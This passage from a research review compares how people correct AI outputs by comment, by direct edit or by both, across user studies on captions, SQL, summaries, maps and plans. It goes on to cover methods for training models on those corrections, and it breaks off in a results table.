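Participants had 30 minutes for up to 100 clips. The researchers divided the clips into four blocks of 25 to see how people's work changed. Everyone got faster, most of all between the first and second blocks. Average quality held steady for three blocks and dropped in the fourth.

The score for free text fell the most between the first block and the last (d = 2.03), ending below the scores for both marking and replacing words. At the same time, free text became significantly faster than word replacement (d = 0.62). People were apparently writing shorter or less careful sentences. They could enter a vague sentence in a text box, whereas people replacing words still had to find each wrong word and supply another.

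Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues attribute the decline to fatigue or boredom. They measured neither directly, and the time limit could also explain it. People who wanted to finish all 100 clips had an average of 18 seconds for each, including viewing time, and may have hurried towards the end. The last block also excluded anyone who had not reached clip 76 when time ran out. If careful writers were slower, losing some of them could have contributed to the fall in the free-text average in that block.

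Free text lost its advantage within half an hour, whatever the cause. The researchers recognise that an expert correcting a table for their own review has more reason to stay careful than a student earning credit. But a long table can take far more than half an hour, so comments written late in such a session are worth checking before anyone relies on them.

### Training two models on the corrections

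The researchers then tested whether better feedback also made better training data. They used two vision-language models, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Video-LLaVA, which take both video and text as input. Each model had to classify whether a description matched its video. The researchers split the 100 clips into 80 for training, 10 for validation (checks during development) and 10 for the final test.

They also had Llama 3 turn the simpler kinds of feedback into full sentences, to see whether that would make up for the missing detail. Each cell in the table shows the accuracy after training on the original feedback, followed by the accuracy after training on Llama 3's sentences.

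| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video (%) | Video-LLaVA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Yes/no | 80 / 78 | 65 / 26 |
| Marked errors | 80 / 76 | 57 / 39 |
| Replaced words | 84 / 85 | 68 / 82 |
| Free text | 90 | 75 |

Among the original, unrewritten forms of feedback, free text produced the most accurate models. But for Video-LLaVA, word replacements did better than free text once Llama 3 had rewritten them as a sentence. The rewriting added no knowledge about the video, so the same correction must have been easier for the model to use in that form. When people had only answered "no" or marked an error, Llama 3 had to guess the right answer, and its guesses made the training data worse.

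Ten test clips are too few to rank the methods. Each clip accounts for 10 percentage points of accuracy, more than the gap between free text and replaced words in either model. Accuracies such as 83.6% (84% in the table) indicate that the researchers scored more than ten answers, probably by using several people's feedback on each clip, but those answers still cover only the same ten clips.

The prompts contained the person's feedback next to the description, and in the yes/no condition this feedback amounted to the answer. If the test prompts had the same form, the accuracies partly measure how well a model reads feedback rather than what it learned about videos. The most dependable result is probably that any feedback produced a large gain, since even yes/no answers, which took people the least time, raised LLaVA-NeXT-Video's accuracy from 40% to 80%.

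### Earlier comparisons on database queries

Before these experiments, *An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery and Repair* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of repairing faulty SQL. The faulty queries came from three models of the time, and 26 people from a university campus had 45 minutes to repair as many as they could. Nine were SQL novices, ten knew some SQL, and seven were experienced.

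The software randomly assigned one tool for each query, so everyone used several tools but only one at a time. They could also edit the SQL by hand. One tool showed a step-by-step explanation of the query and let people replace table names, column names or values using a drop-down menu. Another showed the query as a diagram. The third was a chatbot that asked multiple-choice questions and accepted some typed corrections.

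| Method | Repaired correctly | Average time, correct repairs | Average time, easy queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing by hand | 55% | 110 s | 32 s |
| Explanation and drop-down menus | 56% | 111 s | 56 s |
| Diagram | 60% | 116 s | 79 s |
| Chatbot | 53% | 129 s | 96 s |

Neither the success rates nor the overall times differed significantly. With roughly 140 queries per method, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points in success rate. The only significant difference was on easy queries, where editing by hand was fastest and took a third as long as using the chatbot. This result fits the prediction for local errors better than the graph experiment's result does.

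The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers counted a repair as hand editing whenever someone ignored the step-by-step tool and edited the SQL directly. Experienced users did this for about half the queries on which they had the tool, compared with 14% for novices. The hand-editing results therefore come disproportionately from people who knew SQL, yet only 55% of those repairs were correct.

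Sixteen of the 26 participants ranked the chatbot last. One asked it to change a column in one clause and found that it had also made a collateral change to a column in another. The chatbot was weak by today's standards, so its failures don't show how a current model would handle comments. The limits of the drop-down menus still apply. They could replace a name but could not add, delete or rearrange a clause, so they couldn't fix most structural errors.

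Ning and colleagues also classified errors by what the model had got wrong. They conclude that people did better on local errors, such as a wrong value, than on errors that involved several tables. Their own figures do not agree on this. One set comes from the comparison of the four methods and the other from a separate analysis of error types:

| What was wrong | Repaired correctly, method comparison | Repaired correctly, error analysis |
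|---|---|---|
| Table | 36% | 47% |
| Column | 57% | 54% |
| Missing or extra clause | 50% | 50% |
| Value | 33% | 61% |
| Condition | 33% | 60% |
| Function such as a sum or count | 27% | 51% |

Value errors are among the easiest to correct in the second set and among the hardest in the first. Until someone explains this difference, the success rates for individual error types cannot support a conclusion either way.

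*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, added the errors of a system built on GPT-4 but no new user experiment. That system failed on 304 of 2,288 questions, compared with 431 for the best of the older models, and 92% of its failures were on questions that at least one older model had also failed. The remaining errors were not all simple. A third of the system's faulty queries had a missing or unnecessary clause, while 19% needed only one word changed.

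### Editing an explanation instead of the query

A newer experiment, reported in *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024), found much larger differences. It tested a tool that explains a query in numbered steps of plain English and lets the user rewrite any step. For example, a user who wants records from the first quarter can take the step "Keep the records where month is January" and change "January" to "between January and March". A model then revises the corresponding part of the SQL.

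The user types over text, but the change has no effect until a model interprets it, so this is descriptive feedback tied to a particular place in the text. It suits people who cannot read SQL, including half of the 30 participants.

Each person used three tools: SQLucid and versions of the chatbot and the drop-down menus from Ning and colleagues' study. All three ran on the same model, and each was used in a separate ten-minute session of eight tasks.

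| Tool | Tasks completed | Completed tasks that were right | Tasks right, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 3.0 | 56% | 1.6 |
| Drop-down menus | 5.4 | 67% | 3.5 |
| Editable explanation | 6.6 | 85% | 5.6 |

All three tools started from a correct query about half the time, so the difference came mainly from what people could do to fix the incorrect queries. The gap was widest on the hardest tasks, which often need a new clause. On these, participants got an average of 1.14 out of two tasks right with SQLucid and 0.35 with the menus.

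SQLucid also highlighted the relevant data and showed the result of every step, which the other tools did not do in the same way. In a follow-up with eight people, Tian and colleagues removed both features. Accuracy fell only from 84.3% to 81.6%, though people finished fewer tasks, so most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from the editable explanation. People did not edit the SQL itself in any condition, so the experiment shows that flexible language beats restricted menus but leaves open whether it beats direct editing by someone who knows SQL.

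Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, recruited people who knew SQL but did not compare forms of correction. Ten participants received drafts from a commercial tool based on GPT-4o and could edit them by hand or change them through a chat. Another ten wrote their queries from scratch. Those with drafts took 31% less time per query but got 46% right, against 64% for those without. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points without one person whose system repeatedly timed out. Both groups produced a little over four correct answers an hour.

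About half of the wrong answers in the first group came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. For example, four people counted 39 authors named Adam when there were 21, because their queries also matched the surname Adams. No form of feedback would have helped them, because they had not noticed anything wrong. Ipeirotis and Zheng attribute the time saved to the model's first draft and argue that users still have to check the results.

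### What a fixed method leaves out

Without random assignment, most of these comparisons would be unreliable, because experienced SQL users choose to edit by hand and novices look for help. A difference between two methods might then only reflect a difference between the people who chose them. Random assignment also shows how a method performs on tasks for which nobody would choose it, such as building an entire graph by clicking.

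But people at work do choose their method, and their choices can save time. In the database study, editing by hand was fastest on easy queries (32 seconds on average), the step-by-step tool on medium ones (110 seconds) and the chatbot on hard ones (125 seconds). Someone who repaired one query of each difficulty and always picked the fastest method would need 268 seconds, compared with 290 for editing all three by hand. This 8% saving is probably an overestimate, because only the differences on easy queries were significant and picking the lowest of several noisy averages exaggerates the benefit. The benefit could be much greater in a table with a few wrong values and one wrong rule, where the methods differ more.

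A fixed method also prevents people from switching methods as they tire. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues suggest using free text early in a session and structured corrections later. Their results make this plausible, but none of their participants changed methods, so it remains untested. Someone who switches has to get used to the new method and might lose some of the speed they gained by practicing the old one.

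These experiments cannot measure how the two forms work together on the same error. A participant who could only click could correct one edge by hand but could not ask for the same change everywhere else, and a participant who could only type could not point at the edge in question.

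## User experiments in which people could combine both forms

Someone who has both a comment box and an editable artefact can choose between them for each correction. Choi and colleagues found that edit with continuation did better than comments in tests with simulated experts. They also ran an experiment with people, in which one condition let participants choose freely between commenting and editing.

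### Three revisions of the same summary

The 15 participants had each written at least one paper in English. Before the session they named papers they knew well, and Gemma 27B summarised a passage from one of them at the length the participant wanted. Each participant revised the summary three times from the same starting draft: once by commenting and having the model rewrite the whole summary, once by edit with continuation, and once using whichever of the two they preferred for each correction. The order of the three methods varied. A 90-minute session covered up to three passages, so participants who finished all three made nine revisions, averaging under ten minutes each.

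These participants could tell when a summary misrepresented a paper, so they were more like real experts than the students who corrected video captions. But a summary is prose, with no cells or arrows to address separately.

Participants rated each method from 1 to 10 on five measures: how satisfied they were with the final summary, whether the model applied their corrections, whether it kept the parts they liked, whether it also improved things they hadn't mentioned, and how tired they felt. Editing scored better than commenting on all five, with the largest gap on tiredness, and the free mix of both scored best on all five. Choi and colleagues present the averages in a chart and report no significance test.

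The mix came first on all five scales, but this is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because the same 15 people filled in every scale. If the three methods were equally good, the mix would come first on any one scale a third of the time. Its chance of coming first on all five would be somewhere between 1 in 243, if the scales were independent, and nearly 1 in 3, if people gave high marks throughout to the method they liked.

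All five outcomes are also self-reported. No independent judge compared the summaries with the papers, so a participant could have been satisfied with a summary that still contained an error.

The interviews help explain the tiredness. Every comment produced a new draft that the participant had to read from start to finish, and the model sometimes repeated a mistake or undid a change that the participant had already accepted. The same re-reading made comments slow in the calculation for the trial table. Participants found editing tedious, though, when they had to remove many small items, and editing made little use of the model's drafting ability when they didn't know how to fix a passage themselves. These two cases resemble the systematic error and the unclear error, for which theory predicts that comments work better.

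People using Gemma 27B felt that edits preserved more of what they liked than comments did, which conflicts with the simulated logic puzzles, where the same model generally kept more correct cells after comments. The most likely reason is that the tasks differ. The model worked out the final grid again after an edit to a puzzle, whereas in a summary the text before an edit stays exactly as it was.

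Choi and colleagues also advised participants against vague, sweeping requests, such as to paraphrase the whole summary. This may have put comments at a disadvantage, since they are good for broad rewriting.

### Maps made by menu, by prompt or by both

Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, measured what people produced as well as how they felt about it. They used cartokit, a tool in which a person chooses data columns, symbols and colours from menus while the software writes a JavaScript program that draws the map. Each menu choice is an edit operation δ, and the finished program e is the starting program e<sub>0</sub> with all the operations applied in order:

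e = δ<sub>n</sub>(… δ<sub>2</sub>(δ<sub>1</sub>(e<sub>0</sub>)))

A second version of the tool adds a prompt box. GPT-5 translates each prompt into a sequence of the same operations. For example, a request to show the Democratic vote share by precinct in a political colour scheme becomes four operations that shade the areas, select the data column, divide its values into equal intervals and apply a red-to-blue scale.

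In this version, a prompt is descriptive feedback that the model turns into an edit list. The software uses constrained decoding, which stops the model from writing operations that the tool does not allow. This prevents the invalid operations that spoiled some edit lists in the plan benchmark, but the model can still write a valid operation that is wrong.

Eighteen people took part, 12 of them data journalists. Half were experienced JavaScript programmers and half were near-novices, though many of the near-novices were expert map-makers. Everyone used three tools, in varying order. Two were the versions of cartokit, and the prompting-only tool was a different product, GitHub Copilot with GPT-5, which writes program code as text. With each tool, participants had 30 minutes to reproduce a map from *The Washington Post* and ten minutes to make any map they liked from other data. They built maps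 from scratch rather than correcting a model's draft, though they had mistakes to correct whenever a prompt went wrong.

The workload figures in the table are averages of six self-ratings, such as effort and frustration, on a scale from 0 to 20 where lower is better.

| | Menus only | Prompts only (Copilot) | Menus and prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper maps completed | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
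| Median time for these maps | 5m17s | over 30m | 7m11s |
| Workload, newspaper map | 4.33 | 10.02 | 4.86 |
| Workload, free choice of map | 4.88 | 10.51 | 4.95 |

Ziegler and colleagues also compared each person's times with both forms and with menus alone. The median participant took 4m23s longer with both, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1m58s faster to 7m36s slower, so the difference may be due to chance.

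When people had both forms, they rarely used the prompt box. Of the 2,946 edit operations they made, 181 (6.14%) came from prompts. This share overstates how often people prompted, because they wrote only 55 prompts and each produced about three operations on average. If each prompt and each manual edit counts as one action, prompts were about 2% of the total. Fourteen of the 18 people began by editing manually, and four never wrote a prompt while reproducing the newspaper map.

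### What people asked the model to do

Participants who avoided prompts mostly said they already knew which menu to use. When they did write a prompt, it was often to avoid repetitive work. Setting the boundaries between colour classes by hand took six to nine inputs, so one participant asked the model for steps of 10 percentage points moving away from zero. Five people styled one layer of the map by hand and then asked the model to do the same for another layer. This is the combination suggested earlier for the doses in the trial table.

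Three people used prompts as a last resort. One of them wanted to colour power plants by energy source but could not find that column, because under the current settings the menu listed only numerical columns. The participant asked the model how to show the energy source, and it made the change in three operations.

Other participants tried requests that they suspected the menus couldn't handle, such as combining data from two layers. But the model could use only operations that the tool already had, so a prompt could save steps but couldn't make new kinds of changes.

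Some prompts also produced new errors that people then had to correct. One participant asked the model to match the 2020 election layer to the 2024 layer, allowing for the different scale of the data. The result was close but missed three settings, which the participant fixed by hand. Four other participants fixed partly successful results the same way.

Another participant asked for a map shaded by the Democratic lead. The model used the total votes column instead, and the participant didn't notice because the map looked plausible. Participants who had only menus never worried that an edit had changed too much or too little, because they had made every edit themselves.

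### Why the Copilot result is hard to interpret

The completion rate was 50% with Copilot and 100% with cartokit, which combined prompts with direct editing, but the two conditions differed in more than the editing. Copilot returned whole programs, sometimes more than 600 lines long, which participants had to copy into a separate program to run. In over half the sessions, its code at some point produced no visible output. The prompt box in cartokit could not break the program. Isolating the effect of the menus would have required a version of cartokit with only the prompt box.

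In the Copilot sessions, some requests caused changes that participants had not asked for. One participant had a map of power plants with symbols sized by capacity and asked for the symbols to be coloured by category. Copilot added the colours but removed the sizing. Another participant, whose map displayed two datasets correctly, asked for new sizes and colours, and the resulting program ran out of memory. The participant then made a simpler request to get back to a working map, but the result showed only the legend. In cartokit, people could undo a prompt's operations one at a time.

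Copilot's failures are also out of date. Ziegler and colleagues started the sessions in August 2025, and in July 2026 they gave the task descriptions to Claude Code, a coding agent, running Opus 4.8. It reproduced two of the three maps without help and the third after two more prompts from a researcher who knew the data. The maps took 6m36s, 11m30s and 20m36s, not counting the time to write the descriptions. A newer agent could probably have raised the completion rate for prompting, but two of the three times are still longer than the median for people using either version of cartokit.

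All 18 participants had experience with graphical mapping or drawing software, and people who rarely use such software might well have divided their work differently. Only 11 had used a language model for programming. How often participants had done so did not predict who finished the map with Copilot, though 18 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### Repairing faulty plans

He and colleagues studied a situation closer to that of an expert with a faulty artefact. They gave 13 participants plans for answering questions such as the average number of chapters in the *Harry Potter* books, or the distance between the birthplaces of two basketball players. The plans could contain different kinds of error. Participants had to repair each plan, run it and submit an answer. GPT-4o made the changes they requested in comments.

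Each participant repaired four plans with basic tools and four with extended ones. The basic tools already let people both comment on the whole plan and edit its graph by hand. The extended tools also let them comment on a selected part, and merge or split subtasks by hand or automatically. The experiment therefore compared two versions of combined feedback, and no group only commented or only edited.

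| Average per task | Basic tools | Extended tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71.2% (37 of 52) | 63.5% (33 of 52) |
| Essential steps in the plan, out of 3 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Time in minutes | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Editing actions | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| Rounds of revising and running | 3.6 | 3.4 |

He et al. had expected better plans with the extended tools. The 7.7-point gap in correct answers is too small to show that the extra tools did harm, since its margin of error would be about 18 points either way if all the answers were independent. But people with the extended tools performed about 50% more actions, with no sign of a better result.

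Participants also rated the two forms on seven-point scales. With the basic tools, they felt that hand edits matched their intentions better than comments did (6.4 against 5.6) but required more mental effort (4.4 against 4.0). The pattern was the same with the extended tools. These ratings fit the view that editing avoids misinterpretation by the model but requires the person to express the change in nodes and arrows.

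The table below summarises which faults people tended to correct with each form.

| What needed changing | What people tended to use | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A loose connection, a wrong input or output name, a short description | Hand edit | They knew the fix and wanted to control exactly what changed |
| Missing steps, a large task to break up, outputs to revise across the plan | Comment on the whole plan | It took little manual work, though they then had more to check |
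| One overloaded subtask, an input mismatch, steps to duplicate | Comment on a selected part | The rest of the plan stayed as it was |
| Redundant subtasks, or one that combined too much | Automatic merge or split | A large change needed almost no instruction |
| A wrong formula, or a result that didn't fit the question | Diagnostic comment, sometimes followed by a prescriptive one | They had seen a failure and were looking for its cause |

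Most of this agrees with the theoretical predictions. People made small corrections themselves when they knew what to change, and gave the model larger ones that would have taken many steps. This division was not strict, and people fixed mismatched inputs either by hand or by commenting on that part of the plan. Their choice also depended on the type of question. For the questions about books and university tuition, which needed many parallel steps, people wrote comments. For questions that chained several facts together, they edited by hand so that they could connect the steps and check the intermediate results.

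People used comments mainly as a faster way to specify edits. Nearly all the comments were prescriptive and left little for the model to work out, and many of those on the whole plan referred to subtasks by number. With the extended tools, people wrote 42 comments on selected parts and 39 on the whole plan.

When asked afterwards for their favourite method, five people chose the automatic merge and split, four chose comments on a selected part, four chose comments on the whole plan, and nobody chose editing by hand. Yet people kept returning to hand edits to finish a repair. The question allowed only one answer and did not offer a mix of methods, so a method could get no votes even if everyone needed it.

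### Restructure by comment, then polish by hand

Participants in the summary experiment said they worked most efficiently when they first restructured the text with comments and then edited the details. People repairing plans often worked in the same order. They commented to get the broad structure right, reconnected arrows and refined descriptions by hand, and ran the plan again. Ten of the 13 inspected the plan thoroughly before first running it, and the other three ran it early to see what failed, but both groups then settled into this cycle.

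*Demonstrating chart-plot* (2026) reports a small study of a tool for charts in academic papers. The four participants, all computer science researchers, found chat best for large changes, such as restructuring a layout with several axes. For small, precise changes to the geometry, they preferred to click on the element and adjust it. The paper recommends offering both. However, the ratings compared the tool with an ordinary coding model, so they can't show whether both forms together work better than either one alone.

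When each comment regenerates the whole artefact, it makes sense to comment before editing by hand. A later comment can undo a value the expert has just typed, and the expert must check the whole artefact again after each one. In the trial table, an expert who sends all the comments together and then edits by hand needs one full reading (216 seconds), while one who alternates between commenting and editing, with three separate rounds of comments, needs three (648 seconds).

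The map-makers who copied the style of a layer worked in the reverse order, editing first and then asking the model to repeat the pattern. This was safe because the model replied with a list of operations, and anything not on the list stayed unchanged. Editing first also gave the model an example to follow.

The better order therefore depends on how the software carries out a comment. If the software regenerates the artefact, hand edits should come last. If it applies a list of operations to named parts, the expert can edit one case first and use it as an example for the rest.

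### Is a mix better than editing alone?

Choi and colleagues conclude that comments and edits complement each other. For this to be true of the finished artefact, using both must produce a better result than either form alone, or match the better form with less effort. Beating the weaker form is not enough, because a person who has both can ignore the weaker one.

Their ratings cannot establish this. People who can freely mix comments and edits can still use only one of them, so if they choose well, they should do at least as well as with either form alone, apart from the effort of choosing. They may also enjoy having a choice. And no independent judge assessed the summaries, so people may have preferred the mix even if its summaries were no better.

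The map experiment comes closer to a proper test because it has an editing-only condition in the same tool. Adding prompts to the menus did not raise the completion rate, save time or reduce the workload. But the experiment could have missed some benefits. All 18 people succeeded with menus alone, so the completion rate could not rise. The confidence interval for the time difference includes a saving of nearly two minutes, more than a third of the median time with menus. Both versions offered the same edit operations, so any benefit had to come from finding or repeating them faster. The newspaper maps may not have involved enough repetition for that.

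Ziegler and colleagues describe another way the forms might support each other. Ten people who had used cartokit first structured their Copilot prompts around its concepts, such as layer types and colour classes. Ziegler and colleagues think this vocabulary helped the near-novices most, and point out that three of the four who completed the map with Copilot had used cartokit first. But so had two thirds of all participants, so three out of four is about the proportion expected by chance. The wording of the prompts suggests that people borrowed from the menus, but the completion figures are weaker evidence that borrowing helped.

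The menus helped people notice and repair mistakes in the model's response to a prompt. When one participant asked for intervals of 0.25, the model chose equal intervals instead, and the menu settings showed the mistake almost immediately. Editing is therefore a useful addition to comments, but the benefit of adding comments to editing is less certain and probably depends on how many systematic errors or missing parts the artefact has.

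None of these experiments gave experts the same faulty artefacts in one tool and compared comments, edits and both. Such an experiment would also need to be much larger, with about 290 independent repairs per condition, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct repairs from 70% to 80%. He et al. had 52 repairs per set of tools, and these were not all independent because several came from each person.

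### The cost of choosing

People who have both forms must decide which to use. Some of Choi and colleagues' participants called this decision a small burden. They reduced it by editing by default and commenting only when editing did not work. One map-maker described weighing, for each prompt, the work it would save against the work of checking the result.

People using both forms to make maps averaged about 82 edit operations per task, so taking one second before each to decide which form to use would add 82 seconds. The median times for the two versions of cartokit differed by 114 seconds. People probably didn't pause every time, though, since most rarely considered the prompt box and one admitted forgetting it. Failed prompts and slow replies from GPT-5 are at least as plausible an explanation for any lost time.

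The choice also depends on first impressions. Ten of the 18 map-makers stopped using prompts after failures, some after a single one. One recalled thinking, "Ok, not using that." This may have been sensible when a menu offered an easy alternative, but a person who gives up on comments after one bad result could end up correcting a systematic error by hand, row after row. Others never tried prompts, including one participant who struggled with the menus for longer than almost anyone else but was unsure whether prompts had to be in technical language.

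When people repairing plans saw a change as risky, they tended to edit by hand or comment on a small selection, which limited what they had to check afterwards. One person compared commenting on the whole plan to rolling dice and avoided regenerating entire graphs for fear of ruining them.

In sessions lasting between 70 minutes and nearly three hours, He and colleagues observed that participants often recalculated results and inspected intermediate outputs at first, but checked less in the second half and accepted answers that looked plausible. The researchers attribute this to fatigue and do not report how much checking declined.

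They also report that trust rose from 3.6 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. However, the first question was about the accuracy of information from language models in general, and the second was about the automatic merge and split, so the two numbers don't show how much any one attitude changed. The decline in checking is the greater concern for combined feedback, because a tired person can still choose whichever form is easiest to write. A comment on the whole plan is easy to write but leaves the most to check.

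## What a model can learn from comments and edits

An expert who corrects a table of clinical trials this month may need a similar table next month and would prefer not to convert the doses again. The model does not retain the correction by itself. Someone has to turn it into training data or into an instruction included with every new task.

### Six uses of one correction

For *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) collected corrections of short Python programs. Each correction includes a comment and an edit. One task was to add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The model's function sorted the list and added the first three numbers, even if some were zero or negative. Given −5, 0, 10, 20 and 30, it would return 5 instead of 60. The comment said that the code should ignore zero and negative numbers. The edit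 inserted one line that removes them before sorting.

| Form | Use | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Target to imitate | The task, followed by the corrected function |
| Edit | Preferred pair | The corrected function, ranked above the faulty one |
| Edit | Cost | A penalty for the faulty function: one line added to three, or 0.33 |
| Comment | Critique to imitate | The task and the faulty function, followed by the comment |
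| Comment | Guide for revision | A new function that a model writes after reading the comment |
| Comment | Written rule | "Check that the code respects every restriction in the task" |

The edit doesn't show why the line was added, so a model could learn from it either to read tasks more carefully or to delete negative numbers from every list it sorts. The second lesson would break other programs. The comment gives the reason but doesn't fully specify the result. For example, it leaves out what the function should return if the list has only two positive numbers, while the edited function adds those two.

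### Imitation, preference and cost

Misra and colleagues compared the three uses of an edit mathematically. Let x be the task, y the model's output and y′ the edited version, and let π(y | x) be the probability that the model in training writes y. Imitation raises the average of log π(y′ | x). For preferred pairs, they use a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the average of

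log σ( β log [π(y′ | x) / π<sub>0</sub>(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π<sub>0</sub>(y | x)] )

Here π<sub>0</sub> is the model before training, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. Training makes the edited version more likely relative to the original. The third use trains a function to predict how much a person would edit an output, then trains the model to write outputs with a low predicted amount of editing.

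The analysis assumes that people tend to edit towards better outputs, and that each edit has at least a probability γ of reaching the best one. If D measures how far a set of outputs is from the ideal, then

D(edited) ≤ (1 − γ) · D(original)

A model trained to imitate the edits can reproduce the gap they leave, however many edits it is trained on. If D(original) is 0.6, thorough edits with γ = 0.9 leave a gap of at most 0.06, while partial edits with γ = 0.2 can leave 0.48. Preference learning doesn't have this limit because, much as in coactive learning, the edited version only has to be better than the original. But the pairs of original and edited outputs must cover the kinds of output that the trained model might produce. Learning from cost also needs good coverage, and works best if a simple function can predict the cost.

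Misra and colleagues tested this with simulated users. Llama 3.1 8B wrote summaries and emails, and Qwen3 32B edited them to fit hidden style preferences that depended on the type of document. A thorough editor applied all the preferences each time, and a partial editor applied only some. After training on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, each model wrote 200 new texts for the thorough editor. The table gives the average size of the edits still needed, relative to text length, so lower is better.

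| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As predicted, imitation worked much better with thorough edits than with partial ones, at least for summaries. Preference learning worked better than imitation with partial edits, but in one case the trained model did worse than the untrained one. The last method tries the three trained models on new tasks and increasingly uses the one whose output needs the fewest edits. It was never the best method, but it avoided the worst failures. The researchers did not train a model on the predicted cost because doing so was hard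 to implement.

The same edited summaries led to results between 0.21 and 1.08, depending only on the training method. An experiment that compares edits with comments but tries only one method of training on the edits could therefore badly underestimate how much a model can learn from them.

### Guessing the reason behind an edit

The summary and email tasks come from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). Their system, CIPHER, leaves the model, GPT-4, unchanged. After each substantial edit, it prompts GPT-4 to describe the preference that best explains the change. For a new document, it looks up the preferences it inferred for similar documents and adds them to the instructions.

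For the best version of each method, the table gives the total number of tokens that a simulated user inserted, deleted or replaced over 200 documents.

| What the model received | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier edits | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Similar past edits, as examples | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| Inferred preferences | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

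A written explanation of past edits was more useful than the edits themselves, especially for emails. But the explanations were often wrong. For example, the user wanted summaries of paper abstracts written like tweets, with simple English, foreshadowing and emojis. Late in the test, CIPHER still described this preference as "whimsical bullet-point summaries with emojis", which was right about the emojis but wrong about the bullet points.

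The last row of the table suggests how much a complete comment could help. But few real users could write one because, as Gao and colleagues point out, people may not be aware of all their preferences. Edits can show preferences that users wouldn't think to put into words.

### Marking an error or correcting it

*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), an earlier study of machine translation, measured how long each kind of feedback takes and what a model learns from it. Ten people, mostly translation students, checked German translations of English talks. They corrected some sentences and only marked the wrong words in others, which is similar to leaving a diagnostic comment. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one.

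The researchers then trained the translation system to imitate the corrected sentences. It also learned from the marked sentences to make the marked words less likely and the others more likely. In the table, BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation (higher is better), and TER measures how much editing the output would need to match that reference (lower is better).

| Training data | BLEU | TER |
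|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 | 58.6 |
| 1,035 corrected sentences | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| A fifth of the corrected sentences | 24.1 | 57.9 |
| 1,042 marked sentences | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| Sentences with random words marked | 24.1 | 58.1 |

The third and fourth rows represent about the same human effort, and marking scored better except on a third measure, METEOR, where the two tied. All the gains are small, and even random marks improved the TER score, so some of the benefit must have come simply from training on the language of talks.

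People who could rewrite a sentence almost always did, leaving only 3 sentences unchanged when correcting, compared with 273 when marking. Kreutzer and colleagues found that many of the edits changed translations that were already adequate. An edited sentence doesn't show a model which changes were necessary and which were a matter of taste. Taste should have less influence on edits to a table of doses, but it could well affect edits to column names or the wording of steps in a plan.

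### Revisions that the model writes itself

A model can also train on the revisions it writes in response to comments. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), 100 human comments on summaries were enough for a GPT-3 model to match human writers. Evaluators preferred its summaries to human ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on its own unrevised summaries. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) found that this method can work better than training on human-written summaries.

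Chen and colleagues got a similar result for programs. They trained a model with 6.1 billion parameters on revisions that were guided by comments and passed the tests, which raised the share of problems it solved on the first try by 10 percentage points. This worked better than training it on programs that people had repaired by hand. But the model that wrote the revisions had learned from human repairs paired with comments, so the result supports collecting both comments and repairs at least as much as it supports collecting comments alone.

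A model can learn more from a model's revision than from a person's, possibly because the model's revision is already close to what it would write and so is easier to learn. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) designed their method around this idea in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in two answers, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better answer. Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time and was trained to prefer each version to the one before.

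Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds, and the full procedure took 455, only 9% longer. Human judges compared the models, and the researchers converted the judges' choices into Elo ratings, as in chess. The untrained model scored 1383, the model trained on choices alone 1465, and the model trained on stepwise revisions 1634. A model trained only on the first and last version of each answer scored nearly as high, at 1612.

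DPO sometimes failed badly on these revisions because the two versions in a pair were so similar, so the researchers had to use a different training method. Pairs made from a table could be even more similar, since an edit may change only a single cell.

### Separate models for commenting and editing

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, collected comments and edits from more than 7,000 people. Three to five people commented on each model answer. Other people then edited the answer, following the three comments that agreed most about its quality. The edits therefore show how people carry out comments, not what experts would have changed on their own. Most of the answers were prose, but about a quarter of the edited ones were about programming.

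Wang and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.3 70B to write comments, using comments on 81,642 answers, and another to make edits, using 14,461 edited answers. At first the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged. They suspect that it had learned to copy because most words in a typical edited answer stay the same. They fixed this with reinforcement learning that rewarded good edits more than unchanged answers or edits that ignored the comments. A model trained on edited tables will probably have the same problem, since most cells don't change.

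In use, the first model writes ten comments on an answer, and the second applies up to three of those that ask for improvements. The table shows scores on Arena Hard, which has difficult prompts, and AlpacaEval, which has easy ones. All the answers came from the same model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B.

| System | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 85.0 | 57.6 |
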